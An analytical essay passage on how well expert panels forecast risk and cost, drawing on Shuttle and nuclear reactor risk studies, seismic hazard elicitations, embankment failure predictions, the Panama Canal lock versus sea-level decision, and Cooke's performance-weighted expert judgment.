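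The recalculated figures still come from a model, and analysts built that model knowing which accidents had happened. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. The chance of one loss or none at that risk is 27%, so the record is consistent with the recalculation but also with a considerably lower risk.

### How to count a meltdown

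In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed using fault trees and adding up the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. It estimated that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt in each year of operation.

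The NRC then commissioned an outside review, which Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) published as *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Its chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, summarized the main finding in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. The reviewers had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had set the risk too high or too low, but they were sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". In the terms used for cost ranges, the team was overconfident but not clearly optimistic.

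In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund, was more confident in the study's results. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that they probably overstated the risk considerably, and that if they understated it, it was by a factor of less than four.

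Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cores also melted at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. There are several reasonable ways to compare these accidents with the prediction of 1 in 20,000.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide to 2012 | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Melted reactors worldwide to 2012 | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 |
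| Accidents worldwide up to Chernobyl | 2 | about 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents worldwide from causes in the study | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Accidents in the United States to 2012 | 1 | roughly 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it. That makes sense for estimating how often such disasters begin, but an estimate of the risk per reactor should count all three reactors that melted down there. Including reactors where less fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate further.

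Benjamin and colleagues also give the 1 in 2,000 figure for the early years, and conclude that the total risk in 1975 was four to ten times the prediction. The upper end is doubtful, because ending the period just after an accident always makes the rate look high.

The 1 in 15,000 figure excludes Three Mile Island, where poor instruments misled the operators, and Chernobyl, where the operators took dangerous actions that existing risk analyses didn't cover. With those accidents excluded, the prediction looks good, but only for the risks that analysts had thought of. A utility choosing a reactor and the people who live near it also face the risks that analysts hadn't thought of.

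People also dispute which reactors to count. The study covered American designs, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with very different physics and no comparable containment building. If the true rate were 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in 4,000 American reactor-years would be 18%, so the American record hardly contradicts the study. At the same rate, the chance of three or more accidents in the worldwide record would be only about 4%.

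None of these counts can show whether the study ranked the designs correctly. It analysed one pressurised water reactor and one boiling water reactor, and estimated about 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years for the first and 3 for the second. Confirming that difference to the same statistical standard as before would take nearly 800,000 reactor-years of operation for each type. By 2012, the world's reactors of all types had together run for about 15,000.

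### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

Reactors also have to withstand earthquakes, but strong ones are so rare in the central and eastern United States that experts have little data on them. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did a study for the NRC, and EPRI did its own for the utilities. Both estimated the seismic hazard, meaning how often shaking of a given strength would occur, at largely the same nuclear sites.

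Livermore questioned 11 experts separately about where earthquakes occur and how often, and five others about how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. EPRI formed six teams of earth scientists, who worked from the same data and discussed their interpretations at workshops. Livermore's average hazard estimates were often several times higher than EPRI's, and about ten times higher at some sites, but the medians were much closer.

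Much of the gap came from how the studies handled disagreement. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts favoured a model with much stronger shaking than the others did, which raised the average. Suppose four experts put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800, and almost all of it comes from the fifth expert's estimate. That expert could be right, but whether the average fairly represents expert opinion depends on whether one-fifth of informed specialists would hold that view or the panel happened to include the only one who did.

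Livermore later went back to its experts with better questions about earthquake rates and the uncertainty of ground motion. Its revised results, which the NRC published in 1994, were considerably lower and closer to EPRI's. The experts had learned little new about the geology in the meantime, so most of the change came from the new questions.

A committee led by Robert Budnitz, who had also served on the 1978 review group, examined the dispute and published its guidance in 1997 as NUREG/CR-6372. It concluded that many of the main pitfalls in such studies are procedural rather than technical, and recommended that a study represent the centre, body and range of the views that the wider technical community would hold if it had the same information. Experts may argue for their own models, but they must then evaluate everyone's models, including those they reject. Someone must also take responsibility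 for the combined result rather than leave it to a formula. The committee described four levels of study, from a single analyst reviewing the literature to a large panel with formal workshops, so that owners could match the effort to the importance of the decision.

This procedure makes it harder for one unchallenged answer to dominate. It can't show that the community's range contains the true value, because nobody will observe long enough to measure the rate of shaking expected once in 100,000 years.

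### Engineers and an embankment

Researchers can sometimes test safety judgements directly by loading a structure until it breaks. In 1974 a team from MIT added soil to an unfinished motorway embankment north of Boston until the clay beneath it gave way. Seven recognised experts had predicted how much extra soil would cause the failure, each giving a best estimate and a 50% range. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian retells them.

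| | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra soil at failure | 18.7 feet (5.7 m) |
| Experts' average best estimate | 15.6 feet (4.8 m) |
| Experts whose 50% range contained the result | 0 of 7 |
| Experts whose minimum-to-maximum range contained it | 3 of 7 |
| Audience members whose 50% range contained it | 16 of 26 |

The experts' average was about 17% too low, a modest error on the safe side. Christian considers it a good prediction, because failure depends on the embankment's total height and most of that was already there. Their ranges were much worse. All seven experts' 50% ranges missed the actual value, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the ranges were accurate and the experts independent. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because all seven were predicting the same embankment, but four of them also missed with the wider ranges meant to include their extremes.

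The audience had much less time to study the problem, and 62% of its ranges contained the result. Christian says it is unclear why. Perhaps people who knew they were guessing gave wider ranges. Hynes and Vanmarcke also found that the experts meant such different things by "minimum" and "maximum" that the words were almost meaningless without probabilities attached.

A more recent test took place at Ballina in eastern Australia, where engineers had built a bypass over soft clay. Kelly reports in *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise* that many design-stage predictions of how far the road embankments would sink were inaccurate. Engineers had monitored the ground and adjusted the work as they went, which avoided serious trouble but cost money. Researchers then built a 3 m test embankment, invited academics and practising engineers to predict its behaviour, and received 28 predictions.

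The predictors had unusually good data. For a companion exercise on foundations at the same site, Doherty (2017) lists more than 15 boreholes and many laboratory and field tests. The predictions still varied in quality, partly depending on what was being predicted. *Predicted and measured behaviour of a test embankment on Ballina clay* (2018) predicted the settlement well, but not the clay's water pressure or sideways movement. *Predicted and measured behaviour of an embankment on PVD-improved Ballina clay* (2018) reports that its advance predictions partly disagreed with the measured settlement and with how fast the water pressure fell. The fit improved when the team repeated the analysis after seeing the measurements, but explaining a known result is much easier than predicting it.

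Neither test asked engineers to rank designs. A highway on soft ground gives some idea of how hard ranking them could be. *Resolving major discrepancies between predicted and monitored settlements of a highway embankment* describes predicted settlements of 125 to 300 mm, so the worst spot was expected to sink 2.4 times as far as the best. The ground actually sank nearly four times as far as predicted in some areas and less than a fifth as far in others. The ratio of actual to predicted settlement therefore varied by a factor of up to about twenty, more than enough to reverse the predicted order of places a short distance apart.

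### Ordering designs and weak points

Experts can rank designs without good numbers when the gap in safety is very large. Joe Sutter, a former design chief at Boeing who served on the Challenger commission, told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that the Shuttle was the most dangerous vehicle flying. The failure of any one of several hundred parts could destroy it, while an airliner has a backup for virtually every part. His ranking was clearly right whether the Shuttle's risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 200.

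When two designs have similar estimated risks, the comparison depends on how much risk each assessment leaves out. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the ratio of total risk to known risk early in each system's life.

| System | Total risk ÷ known risk |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | about 10 |
| Reactors, compared with the 1975 study | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | about 5 |
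| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| US Army systems, such as helicopters and radar | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

Delta did best because its builders started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Five of Thor's ten launches in its first year had failed. Soviet engineers developed Soyuz and Molniya under extreme time pressure.

These factors can reverse a ranking, as unequal cost overruns can. Suppose an assessment puts a new design's risk at 1 in 1,000 and that of a derivative of an older design at 1 in 400. If the new design's true risk is five times its estimate and the derivative's estimate is correct, the new design's risk is 1 in 200, twice the derivative's. Multiplying both estimates by the same safety margin would still rank the new design as safer.

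The factors are rough. Most of the early rocket programmes had no risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from later failure rates. They also picked systems with long accident histories. Still, the pattern agrees with Marshall and Meckling's finding that the most ambitious designs for new weapons exceeded their cost estimates by the most.

Rankings of sites may be more reliable than rankings of designs. An expert who expects stronger shaking from every earthquake will estimate a higher hazard at every site, which changes the absolute values more than the ranking. In 1991, when the NRC asked utilities to look for seismic weaknesses, its staff used both the Livermore and EPRI studies to sort plants into groups by relative hazard. Regulators can therefore use such estimates while their absolute values are in dispute, but the ranking could still be wrong if both studies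 contain the same error about which regions are active.

Many engineers use risk assessments mainly to rank weak points within one design. Components fail much more often than whole systems, so there is more evidence to check the ranking against. After Challenger, a committee of the National Academies found that NASA did not set priorities among its most critical items or consider how likely each was to fail, and recommended that it do both. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the accident partly on the agency's resistance to probabilistic analysis. NASA's former head of reliability had told the magazine that "statistics don't count for anything".

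The Reactor Safety Study correctly identified some weak points. It found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island fit this finding. A valve stuck open after a routine disturbance, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. However, the study had not included the poor instruments that made this accident so serious.

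The Shuttle is a less encouraging case. Engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the tank could damage the spacecraft. But after many flights survived these problems, NASA rated the risks far too low. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues describe the later assessment as a way to identify the main contributors to risk and help managers reduce it. By then, managers had learned from the two accidents which contributors they had most underestimated.

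## Cases in which expert panels had to choose between designs

Between 1879 and 1906, seven panels chose between the same two designs for a ship canal across Panama. Four recommended locks and three recommended a canal at sea level. The United States built the lock canal and opened it in 1914. The panels left unusually full records of their estimates, votes and arguments, but one canal can't show how often expert panels choose badly. Several engineers also sat on more than one panel, so the seven decisions are not independent tests.

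### Two ways across the isthmus

A canal across Panama had to get through a range of hills and past the Chagres, a river prone to large floods.

The lock plan of 1906 called for an earth dam at Gatun, near the Atlantic, that would turn the Chagres valley into a lake 85 feet (26 m) above sea level. Ships would rise to the lake through three locks, chambers that lift or lower a ship as water flows in or out. They would then cross the lake, pass through the hills in a trench called the Culebra Cut, and descend to the Pacific through three more locks.

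Under the sea-level plan, the bottom of the trench would be 40 feet below sea level, 80 feet deeper than the lock plan required. The canal would still need one lock near the Pacific, where the tides are much larger than in the Atlantic. It would also need a dam at Gamboa to stop the Chagres River from pouring into the channel.

### Seven panels

Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal at sea level, called an international congress in Paris in 1879 to choose a plan for Panama. The congress voted 75 to 8 for a sea-level canal, although only one or two of the French engineers present had ever been to the isthmus, according to *The American Type of Isthmian Canal* (Dryden, 1915), a reprint of a speech Dryden gave as a US senator in 1906. The engineer John Hawkshaw had warned the congress that the Chagres River would drop into a sea-level canal as a waterfall 42 feet high, or 78 feet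 during floods.

De Lesseps's company began digging a sea-level canal in Panama. According to *The Isthmian Canal* (Goethals, 1909), the company switched to locks in 1887 so that ships could use the canal sooner, and went bankrupt in 1889. A second French company took over the works and later sold them to the United States.

| Date | Panel | Choice | Vote, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | Paris congress | Sea level | 75–8 |
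| 1890 | Commission advising the bankrupt company's receiver | Locks | |
| 1898 | Technical committee of the second French company | Locks | Unanimous |
| 1901 | First US canal commission | Locks | |
| February 1905 | Engineering committee of the next US commission | Sea level | |
| January 1906 | International board of 13 engineers | Sea level | 8–5 |
| February 1906 | US canal commission, with new members | Locks | 5–1 |

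Some engineers supported different designs for the Panama Canal on different panels. William Burr, a professor at Columbia University, supported a canal with locks in 1901 and a sea-level canal in 1905 and 1906. Benjamin Harrod proposed adopting the sea-level plan in March 1905 and voted for locks eleven months later. William Hunter, chief engineer of the Manchester Ship Canal, joined the unanimous verdict for locks in 1898 and voted for a sea-level canal in 1906.

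*The Type of the Panama Canal* (Grunsky, 1909) gives Hunter's reason for changing sides. The French company had limited money and a concession with a deadline, so it needed a canal that would open soon and make a profit. The US government had neither constraint. Hunter could therefore recommend a different design without changing his cost forecast for either one.

### The board of 1905

President Theodore Roosevelt appointed the international board in June 1905, with eight American and five European members. In September he told them that he would prefer a sea-level canal if it were only slightly riskier and took only a little longer, but not if it meant great hazard and indefinite delay. So the board had to predict which design would be quicker and less risky, and by how much.

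The board estimated that a sea-level canal would take 12 to 13 years to build and that a lock canal with its lake at 60 feet, the version it had chosen for comparison, would take 10 to 11. This difference of about two years arguably met Roosevelt's condition. But the five members who favoured locks proposed a lake at 85 feet, which would require less digging. They estimated that their canal would be finished about six years before a sea-level one, in which case the sea-level canal would not meet the condition.

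The construction estimates were $247.0 million for the sea-level canal and $139.7 million for the minority's lock canal. Neither included sanitation, civil government, interest or the price of the French company's property.

The majority didn't dispute that a sea-level canal would take longer and cost more to build. William Barclay Parsons, chief engineer of the New York subway, said that a few extra years didn't matter and that even an extra $100 million was unimportant in a work meant to last for all time. Quellennec, a consulting engineer to the Suez Canal Company, accepted the extra cost and time for the sake of safer and easier operation. The two sides therefore agreed on which design would be cheaper and faster to build, but disagreed on which would be safer and on how much the extra money and time mattered.

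George Davis, the board's chairman, later argued that the sea-level canal would be cheaper to run, at $1.55 million a year compared with $2.15 million. That $0.6 million saving was too small to change the cost ranking, because the extra $107 million of construction would have added about $2.1 million a year in interest at the government's 2% borrowing rate for the canal.

Dryden, who supported locks, complained that the board had worked too fast. It held 27 full meetings in 85 days and spent six days on the isthmus. On 16 September 1905 it appointed a committee to prepare a sea-level plan, but it did not appoint one for a lock plan until 3 October, when the members were at sea. The sea-level committee was therefore appointed 17 days earlier, but the dates don't show that this changed anyone's vote.

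Earlier commitments probably mattered more. Davis, Burr and Parsons had recommended a sea-level canal in February 1905, months before they joined the board. The other ten members split five to five. Some members of the minority, which favored locks, had also already made up their minds. Henry Abbot, a retired army engineer, had supported locks on the French committee of 1898.

All five Europeans voted for a sea-level canal, while the Americans favoured locks by five to three. Dryden urged the Senate to trust American engineers, but the members' professional experience may explain the split better than their nationality. Joseph Ripley, who voted for locks, ran the St. Marys Falls (Soo) Canal between Lake Superior and Lake Huron, which used them. Quellennec, who voted for sea level, knew the Suez Canal, which had no locks. Hunter was an exception, because he voted for sea level even though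 the canal he ran in Manchester had locks.

### Ships, locks and dams

The majority feared that a ship would break through the lock gates. In their report, they counted three collisions with lock gates at the Soo in nine years, and three more at Manchester. Parsons worried less about damage to the ship than about damage to the canal. He said that if the lake escaped through broken gates, the water could destroy the section below and close the canal for one to five years. Burr added that the Panama locks would lift ships 50% higher than the lock at the Soo, and that the danger would increase faster than the height.

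The minority considered narrow channels more dangerous than locks. The sea-level canal would be 150 feet wide at the bottom through earth, which made up nearly half its length, and 200 feet through rock. Most of the lock canal would be at least 500 feet wide, because ships would cross a lake. Goethals, the army engineer who took charge of construction in 1907, described the sea-level design as "a narrow tortuous ditch", with 19 miles of curves and at least 22 streams flowing into it. Davis replied that the Suez Canal was longer, narrower and shallower, had sharper bends, and was not dangerous.

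The two sides were partly ranking different risks. The minority expected ships to run aground fairly often in a narrow channel, which may block it for a while. Parsons had in mind a rare accident that could close the canal for years. Neither side estimated how often its accident would happen on each design and multiplied that by the length of the closure, so calling one canal "safer" had no single meaning.

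The majority and Dryden also used accident records differently. The majority cited three collisions at the Soo in nine years, or one every three years. Dryden counted three accidents there, all minor, in more than fifty years, or about one every 17 years. If these were the same three accidents, the two rates differ only because of the period chosen. Accidents per thousand ships would have been a better measure than either.

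The proposed dam at Gatun would be about half a mile wide at its base and rest on earth instead of rock. The engineering committee of February 1905 had called a dam there impracticable because borings to 172 and 139 feet below sea level had not reached bedrock. Burr told the Senate that the dam was "a dangerous experiment on a colossal scale", mainly because water might flow through loose material underneath and undermine it. He also objected to the smaller dams that the minority had planned near the Pacific, which he expected to slide out of place on the slippery mud.

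Goethals replied that the sea-level canal's supporters had forgotten the dam their own plan required at Gamboa. This masonry dam would have to hold back water up to 170 feet deep during floods, twice the depth at Gatun, and its failure would be at least as disastrous. He reported that later investigations at Gatun had found the sand and gravel firmly cemented with clay, and no underground stream. Grunsky, who leaned towards a sea-level canal, also concluded that engineers could build a safe dam at Gatun.

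Burr was wrong about Gatun, where the dam still holds back the lake, but right about the Pacific dams. When builders began them, the fill sank and pushed the mud sideways, and the engineers abandoned the site and moved the locks inland to Miraflores. Goethals maintained that the original dams were possible at a higher cost, and that locks further inland would also be easier to defend. The move did little harm to the lock plan because another site was available.

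The designs also dealt with the Chagres River differently. The lake behind the Gatun dam could absorb the river's floods, and ships would sail over the old valley. In the sea-level plan, the riverbed would be about 50 feet above the surface of the canal where they met, so the canal would depend on the Gamboa dam to control the flow. Hawkshaw had raised the same problem in Paris 26 years earlier.

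### The decision against the majority

The canal commission reviewed the board's two reports in less than four weeks. It thought the majority had underestimated the cost and construction time of its own design, a sea-level canal, and raised the figures to $272 million and at least 15½ years. William Howard Taft, the Secretary of War, expected 18 to 20 years. On 5 February 1906 the commission voted five to one for a lock canal, with Admiral Mordecai Endicott opposed.

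The chief engineer, John Stevens, went further, saying he would choose locks even if both canals cost the same and took equally long to build. Taft conceded that a sea-level canal 300 to 400 feet wide would be better than the minority's lock plan, but thought the time and cost made it impossible. Nobody had submitted a workable estimate for such a canal. Much of the public enthusiasm was for a broad, open strait at sea level, but the board's majority had priced a channel only about half as wide as the one Taft described.

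Roosevelt sent the reports to Congress on 19 February and recommended locks. A Senate committee collected more than 3,000 pages of testimony. On 21 June the Senate voted 36 to 31 for the lock canal, and the House agreed a few days later.

### What the lock canal cost

In 1909 Goethals published new estimates for both designs. The table compares them with the board's figures and, for the lock canal, with the result.

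| | Lock canal | Sea-level canal |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, 1906 estimate | $139.7 million | $247.0 million |
| Construction, 1909 estimate | $297.8 million | $477.6 million |
| Total with purchase, sanitation and government, 1909 estimate | $375.2 million | $563.0 million |
| Final total | about $375 million | never built |
| Digging in the Culebra Cut, 1906 estimate | 53.8 million cubic yards | 110 million cubic yards |
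| Digging in the Culebra Cut, by 1913 | about 100 million cubic yards | never dug |

Over three years, the construction estimate for the lock canal rose by a factor of 2.13 and the estimate for the sea-level canal by a factor of 1.93. The lock canal's original estimate had therefore been slightly further off, but the sea-level canal was still estimated to cost 1.6 times as much, down from 1.8 times.

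Goethals attributed the increase to several causes. Surveys and design changes had raised the amount of work by 50%, and the cost of each unit of work had risen by 20%. Together these account for a factor of 1.8. The board had copied its unit prices from the 1901 report and assumed a ten-hour working day, but Congress later imposed an eight-hour day. Wages and material prices had also risen, and the government was housing its workers much better than planned.

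The first official ship passed through the canal on 15 August 1914. The Panama Canal Authority's *End Of The Construction* puts the final cost at about $375 million, including $50 million paid to Panama and the French company, but excluding about $12 million for fortifications. Goethals had predicted almost exactly this total five years earlier. If the parts of his estimate were as accurate as the total, construction cost about $298 million, or 2.1 times the minority's estimate.

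As with other projects, whether the Panama Canal ran over budget depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. The Panama Canal Authority describes the canal as a rare project that cost less than expected, because the final figure was $23 million below a 1907 estimate. Rogers, in *The Americans succeed in constructing a canal across Panama*, gives a final cost of $366.65 million and puts it about 260% above the original plan. That percentage seems to be a mistake, because his figure is 2.6 times the minority's estimate of $139.7 million, which is an increase of 160%. The minority's estimate also left out purchase and sanitation costs.

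Most of the trouble came from landslides in the Culebra Cut. According to the Panama Canal Authority's *Culebra Cut*, the estimated digging there rose from 53.8 million cubic yards in 1906 to 78 million in 1908, 89 million in 1911 and about 100 million in 1913. Part of the increase came from widening the bottom of the cut from 200 to 300 feet, and slides caused most of the rest. The Authority gives 13,000 cubic yards for the widening, evidently a misprint for 13 million, because 13,000 would cover the extra strip less than an inch deep.

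Some slides happened when rain soaked a loose upper layer and it slipped over harder rock. Cucaracha, the worst of this kind, had been moving at intervals since the French began digging, so the board could have known about it. The largest slides happened when the deepening trench left its steep walls without support at the side and the weak rock underneath gave way. Sometimes the floor rose too. These slides could happen even in dry weather. MacDonald (1915), in *Some Engineering Problems of the Panama Canal in Their Relation to Geology and Topography*, reports that one series on the west side added more than 11 million cubic yards to the first estimates. Engineers had planned a cut at most 670 feet wide at the top, and it ended up 1,800 feet wide.

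The slides continued after the canal opened. In September 1915 the floor of the channel rose more than 30 feet, broke the surface of the water and closed the canal for nine months. Rogers, in *Struggles to make the Panama Canal viable, 1914-39*, counts 26 closures caused by landslides between 1914 and 1986. Parsons had warned of a closure lasting one to five years, but he expected a broken lock to cause it.

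### The canal nobody dug

The finished lock canal cost about $51 million more to build than the board had estimated for a sea-level canal. By July 1914, American crews had also excavated 238.8 million cubic yards, more than the 231 million the board had expected the whole sea-level canal to need. A reader could conclude from these figures that the sea-level plan would have been better value.

Supporters of the sea-level canal were already making this argument in 1909, when the lock canal's estimate had doubled. The comparison is unfair, as comparisons with an unbuilt alternative often are, because only the lock canal's figure reflects what the builders had learned. Goethals pointed out that whatever had raised the cost of the lock canal would have raised the cost of a sea-level canal too.

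By his figures, the 20% increase in unit costs would by itself have raised the sea-level estimate from $247 million to $296 million, almost exactly what the lock canal cost to build. The sea-level canal would have been cheaper only if its builders had avoided nearly all the extra digging that the lock canal required.

They would probably have needed even more. The sea-level plan had rock walls that rose in 30-foot steps, each set back about 20 feet from the one below, for an average slope of 56 degrees. Rogers reports that slopes of 56 degrees in the lock canal's cut slid in 1909 and 1910 without rain or any other obvious trigger. The sea-level plan would have cut 80 feet deeper into the same hills.

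Excluding the deliberate widening, the digging in the lock canal's cut grew by about 62%. If slides had increased the digging in the deeper sea-level cut by the same proportion, it would have grown from 110 million to 178 million cubic yards. At the board's average price for excavation, raised by 20%, the extra digging would have cost about $65 million and brought the total to $361 million, 21% more than the lock canal.

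This calculation is rough and leaves out every other problem the sea-level canal might have had. Goethals put the cost of a sea-level canal at $478 million, 60% more than the lock canal. But he was in charge of building the lock canal and had reason to defend it, and he admitted that parts of his sea-level figure were conjecture, including the cost of the Gamboa dam and of diverting the river while crews built it. Both calculations suggest that the engineers ranked the two canals correctly by cost, though their estimates for both were far too low.

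The evidence on construction time is stronger. If work on the sea-level canal had started in 1906 and kept to the majority's schedule, it would have opened in 1918 or 1919. The lock canal opened about four years earlier, even though slides delayed it by more than two years. Goethals expected the sea-level canal to take at least six years longer than the lock canal, because crews could do little deep excavation until the Gamboa dam held back the river.

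It is less certain which canal would have been safer or more useful. The nine-month closure in 1915 suggests that a deeper cut would have been less reliable than the majority assumed. Ships had to pass through the Culebra Cut in one direction at a time until a widening project ended in 2002, which supports the minority's worry about narrow channels. But ships had grown much larger by then, and the slides were another reason for the restriction.

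Ripley, a member of the minority, had predicted that the lock canal would meet the needs of shipping for 40 to 75 years, while a sea-level canal would need widening after 15 to 25. The Navy outgrew the locks sooner than he expected. It had asked for locks 110 feet wide, and by the 1930s it was designing battleships 108 feet wide to fit them. Congress approved larger locks in 1939, Linda Hall Library's *Panama Canal* reports, but war stopped the work in 1942, and Panama did not start building a new set until 2007. A sea-level canal only 150 feet wide at the bottom would also have been tight for those ships, so the growth in ship size doesn't show that the majority's plan was better.

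### What the split revealed

At Panama, the size of a panel's majority was a poor guide to how well its chosen design would turn out. The most lopsided recorded vote, 75 to 8 in Paris, was for a canal its builders never finished. The French committee of 1898 unanimously favoured locks, which worked. The 1906 board was more closely divided than either, and its majority recommended the canal that would probably have cost more and opened much later.

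The time a panel spent studying the question was more informative, since panels that recommended locks generally took longer. Of the three panels that recommended sea level, the Paris congress took two weeks, the engineering committee of 1905 less than three months, and the international board about four months. Among those that recommended locks, the 1890 commission took about seven months, and the 1898 committee held 97 meetings over two and a half years. The canal commission of February 1906 is an exception because it chose locks within four weeks, but it was reviewing two reports that others had written. The pattern is also weaker than it looks, because both French panels of the 1890s advised clients who had little money and therefore good reason to prefer the cheaper canal.

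Some of the dissenters in 1906 knew things that most of the majority didn't. *Problems of the Panama Canal* (Abbot, 1907) describes the author's technical study of the canal, which lasted about seven years and gave him access to the French company's original notebooks. Abbot used his knowledge of the Chagres to calculate that the lake would supply enough water for 26 ships a day in the driest months, after evaporation and leakage. He also told the board to allow twice as much money and time for a sea-level canal, which was closer to the later estimates than the board's two-year gap.

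The majority also had well-informed members. Hunter had sat on the same French committee as Abbot, and Davis had lived on the isthmus for a year as governor of the Canal Zone, so access to information can't fully explain the vote. Abbot's main advantage was his knowledge of the river, and on that subject his opinion deserved more weight than one vote in thirteen.

No one on the 1905 board clearly stood to profit from either design, but many people in the dispute had a position to defend. De Lesseps had made his name with a sea-level canal and needed investors for another. To change sides, Davis, Burr and Parsons would have had to withdraw advice they had given a few months earlier. Goethals was answering critics of a project he ran. A board that inspected the works in early 1909 endorsed the lock plan, but two of the seven engineers Rogers names on that visit, Frederic Stearns and Isham Randolph,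 had already supported it by signing the 1906 minority report.

Because of such commitments, the most useful testimony comes from people who spoke against their own side. Grunsky wanted a sea-level canal but declared the Gatun dam safe. He also correctly warned that the planned walls of the Culebra Cut were too steep and that builders would have to remove far more material than anyone had estimated. That warning counted more heavily against the sea-level design, which required a deeper cut.

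The split warned Congress that the choice was uncertain, but it drew attention to the wrong parts of the designs. The experts argued for months about the lock gates and the dam at Gatun, and both worked. The estimates were furthest off for the Culebra Cut, where both plans relied on steep walls. Disagreement between experts shows where they know they are uncertain, but an assumption that both sides share can be just as uncertain even though nobody argues about it. In the two earthquake studies of American reactor sites, by contrast, the methods used to question experts and combine their answers had made the disagreement look larger than it was.

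In March 1905, before the board existed, Grunsky refused to vote for the sea-level plan because nobody had drilled down to sea level in the central part of the route, so nobody knew what kind of rock would form the walls. More drilling would have helped, but it might not have revealed the whole problem. Rogers explains that the shale at Culebra looks stiff and strong until it starts to move, and then loses about 80% of its strength. Engineers learned this only from laboratory tests in the late 1940s.

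## Methods for getting better forecasts from experts

The Panama board of 1905 gave each of its 13 engineers one vote, although some knew far more about the Chagres River than others. Giving the best-informed members more influence would clearly help if someone could identify them, but reputation is an unreliable guide. Seven recognised experts predicted when the embankment north of Boston would fail, and the result fell outside all seven of their 50% ranges.

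### Weighting experts by their test results

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed in 1991 that each expert's influence on a forecast should depend on how well they do on a test. Along with the client's questions, each expert answers test questions from the same field, often about ten, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and the expert is claiming that the true values will fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

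Cooke's calibration score measures how well the results fit that claim. The analyst calculates

r = 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p),

where N is the number of test questions, p is the claimed probability of an interval, s is the share of true values that fell into it, and the sum covers all four intervals. If the shares match the claims exactly, r is zero. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose claims were accurate would get an r at least this large by bad luck, which a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives approximately. A score near 0 means that the expert's probabilities are hard to believe.

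The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, compared with a background range wide enough to cover every expert's answers. An expert can raise it by giving narrower ranges, whether or not they contain the true value. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

Here are three invented experts who each answer ten test questions. Their ranges sit in the middle of the background range.

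| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 5, 4 |
| r | 1.5 | 6.2 | 14.7 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Width of 90% range, as share of background | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
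| Weight with a cut-off of 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Expert C's ranges are a quarter as wide as A's, which makes C's information score roughly three times as high. But C's calibration score is less than 1/300 of A's, so C has almost no influence even without a cut-off. Analysts try different cut-offs and keep the one whose combined forecast has the highest product of calibration and information. Under these rules, experts get the highest expected long-run weight by stating what they really believe.

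*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) collected the results of 45 panels with 521 experts in total, on subjects including radiation, gas pipelines, dams and volcanoes. The weighted combination beat a plain average of the experts on 44 panels, as measured by the product of the two scores. By the same measure, it matched or beat the best single expert on 43, although on 15 of those 43 it gave one expert all the weight.

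The weighted combination's advantage came largely from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, the plain average did better than the weighted combination on ten panels and tied with it on five. Weighting also can't make up for a panel on which everyone does badly. Four experts on how radioactive material moves through soil all had calibration scores of about 0.0001, and so did every combination of their answers.

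A high calibration score doesn't prove that experts' forecasts are useful. In one panel, experts forecast the next day's opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange, and the weighted combination of their forecasts had a calibration score of 0.95. But the experts could not predict the opening better than a simple rule based on historical averages.

### Does weighting beat a plain average?

Analysts scored these combinations on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which can make the combinations look more accurate than they would be on new questions. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that there would be little reason to weight experts if the differences between them did not persist beyond the test questions.

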